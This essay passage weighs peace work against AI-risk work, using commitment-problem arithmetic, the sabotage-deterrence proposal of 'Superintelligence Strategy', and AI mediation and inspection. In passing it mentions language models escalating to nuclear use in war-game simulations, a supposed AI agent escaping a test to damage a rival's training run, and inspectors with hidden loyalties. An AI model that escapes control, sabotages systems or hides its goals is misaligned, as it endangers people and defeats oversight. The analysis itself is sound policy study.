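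Working on peace would be the better choice if the risk from AI were below 0.17 points, or if preventing war were about six times easier than reducing AI risk instead of ten times harder. Someone who thought AI was that safe would probably also expect less benefit from peace, since part of the 1.7 points is AI risk. The calculation also assumes an average worker. A diplomat who speaks Mandarin and knows officials in Beijing might be useless in an alignment laboratory, so it isn't absurd to think the comparison shifts sixtyfold toward peace for that person. Clare particularly wants more people who understand both AI and international conflict. They could work on agreements about AI, which may be easier to improve than the whole relationship between the rival powers.

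### Fighting now for fear of losing later

War might make AI more dangerous, but AI could also make war more likely, through what political scientists call a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to fighting, but if one is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep the deal once it has the advantage. The other state may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

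Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance once B has advanced AI. War would cost each side 10.

1. If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B can expect 30.
2. A permanent division of 55 for A and 45 for B would therefore be better for both.
3. After B gets its AI, B can expect 60 from a war and A only 20, so B will want to renegotiate.
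4. B will accept no less than 60 and A no less than 20, which leaves A with something between 20 and 40. If they split the difference, A gets 30.
5. A can see this coming and prefers the 50 it would get by fighting now.

Nuclear weapons change the answer by making war more destructive. If war did 40 worth of damage to each side, fighting now would be worth only 20 to A, while splitting the difference later would still give it 30, so A would wait. But A would wait only if it expected its weapons to still work later. If A expected B's AI to find its missile submarines and disable its command systems, so that B could win 95% of the time with no losses of its own, A could hope for at most 5 by waiting. A would then fight a nuclear war now, because that would still be worth 20.

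80,000 Hours considers a commitment problem central to relations between the United States and China. China's economy has been growing faster, so a division of influence that seems fair today may look unbalanced in twenty years. This gives the United States reason to fear losing ground economically. But the United States is ahead in AI, where China has more reason to fear that the gap will suddenly widen. Each government could therefore believe that its position will weaken relative to the other's.

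*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not greatly raise the chance of war, assuming each state can fully control its own systems. If a weaker country were about to build AGI first, the stronger one would still hesitate to attack, for fear of nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, neither side's lead would be secure enough to justify a war. The essay also draws on political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that races for better weapons are less likely to end in war than races for more weapons, because a single invention can put the trailing side ahead, whereas a large stockpile gives a lasting lead.

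The argument about retaliation holds as long as both sides trust their nuclear forces. But the essay itself supposes that an AGI might get into well-protected military systems, and that a government might not know whether one was already in its radar or communications. That government couldn't be sure its deterrent would survive. The essay's case is stronger if progress is gradual, because a country that falls behind can then hope to catch up and win later.

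A commenter objected to the essay's assumption that governments would control their AI systems. In the commenter's view, a system might stay aligned only while its operators limited its power, and a race would push them to raise the limit a little at a time. Each government would be preparing for what the other might do with an obedient system, even though neither had one. The essay set out to study aligned systems, so the objection doesn't refute it, but it does show that a state could start a preventive war over a capability its rival would never control.

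Leaders would also have to make these judgements quickly. If AI automated much of military research, the balance of power could change within months, and each side would have to guess at more of the other's secrets. A leader might wrongly conclude that the rival was about to pull ahead for good.

The remedy for a commitment problem is to give the weaker side something now that the stronger side can't take back later. For example, B could share the technology or agree to joint control of the most powerful systems before either country has them. This conflicts with Amodei's plan, which depends on the democracies keeping their lead.

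### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argues that states can slow the race by deterring one another from bidding for superintelligence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems to be reaching for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres if nothing else works. The expectation of sabotage is meant to keep any state from making the attempt.

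Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already largely describes the situation, since data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by stating how they would respond to particular provocations and by building large data centres far from cities. The scheme needs no friendship and very little trust. If it worked, it would be a counterexample to the claim that peace must come first, because the hostility between two states would itself restrain their AI.

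There are several reasons to doubt that it would work. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Here it has to act beforehand, against a project whose progress it can only estimate. Suppose that a rival makes a real bid for superintelligence in one year out of 20, and that spies detect nine in ten of these bids but also raise a false alarm in one of every ten quiet years. About two-thirds of alarms would then be false, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly be attacking ordinary AI projects.

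The sabotage might also achieve little. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places, spread its training between sites or put its computers underground. If the decisive advance is a better method rather than a larger training run, there may be nothing to bomb. An attack that delayed the project by three months would be worth the risk only if the attacker could use that time or repeat the attack whenever necessary.

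The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and a government that doubted its rival would dare to launch one might keep building. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat but easier to misread. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and damaged a Chinese training run, the incident would look exactly like the first step of the plan. This gives the two governments another reason to get their incident channel working, though a rival that expects sabotage will be slower to believe that anything was an accident.

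Even successful deterrence would only delay superintelligence. Researchers in both countries would still have to work out how to align it while their governments prepared to wreck each other's machines.

### Could AI help to make peace?

If well-aligned AI could help rivals settle their disputes, it might make sense to align AI before resolving the rivalry. It could look for bargains that negotiators had missed, or warn a leader that a plan rested on a misreading of the other side. It might be most useful for carrying out inspections without revealing military targets, which inspections under the Baruch Plan would have revealed. In principle, an AI inspector could examine a secret site, report only whether it had found a violation, and then be erased along with everything it had seen.

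The evidence for AI as a mediator is promising but comes from much easier disputes. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups of people in Britain discuss divisive public questions. A language model read their opinions and drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved somewhat closer together. But they were not military rivals, and nobody had to trust anyone else to keep a promise. Rival powers may understand each other perfectly and still have no reason to trust that the other will keep an agreement, and better wording doesn't solve this commitment problem.

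In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones might behave better or worse.

Rivals would first have to trust an AI inspector before they could use it to verify a peace. China would not accept one built in the United States unless Chinese experts could confirm that it had no hidden loyalty to the Americans, who would want the same assurance about a Chinese inspector. Working out what an AI system is really trying to do is a central problem in alignment research, and nobody can yet do it reliably for the most capable models. A good part of that research would therefore have to succeed before AI could help.
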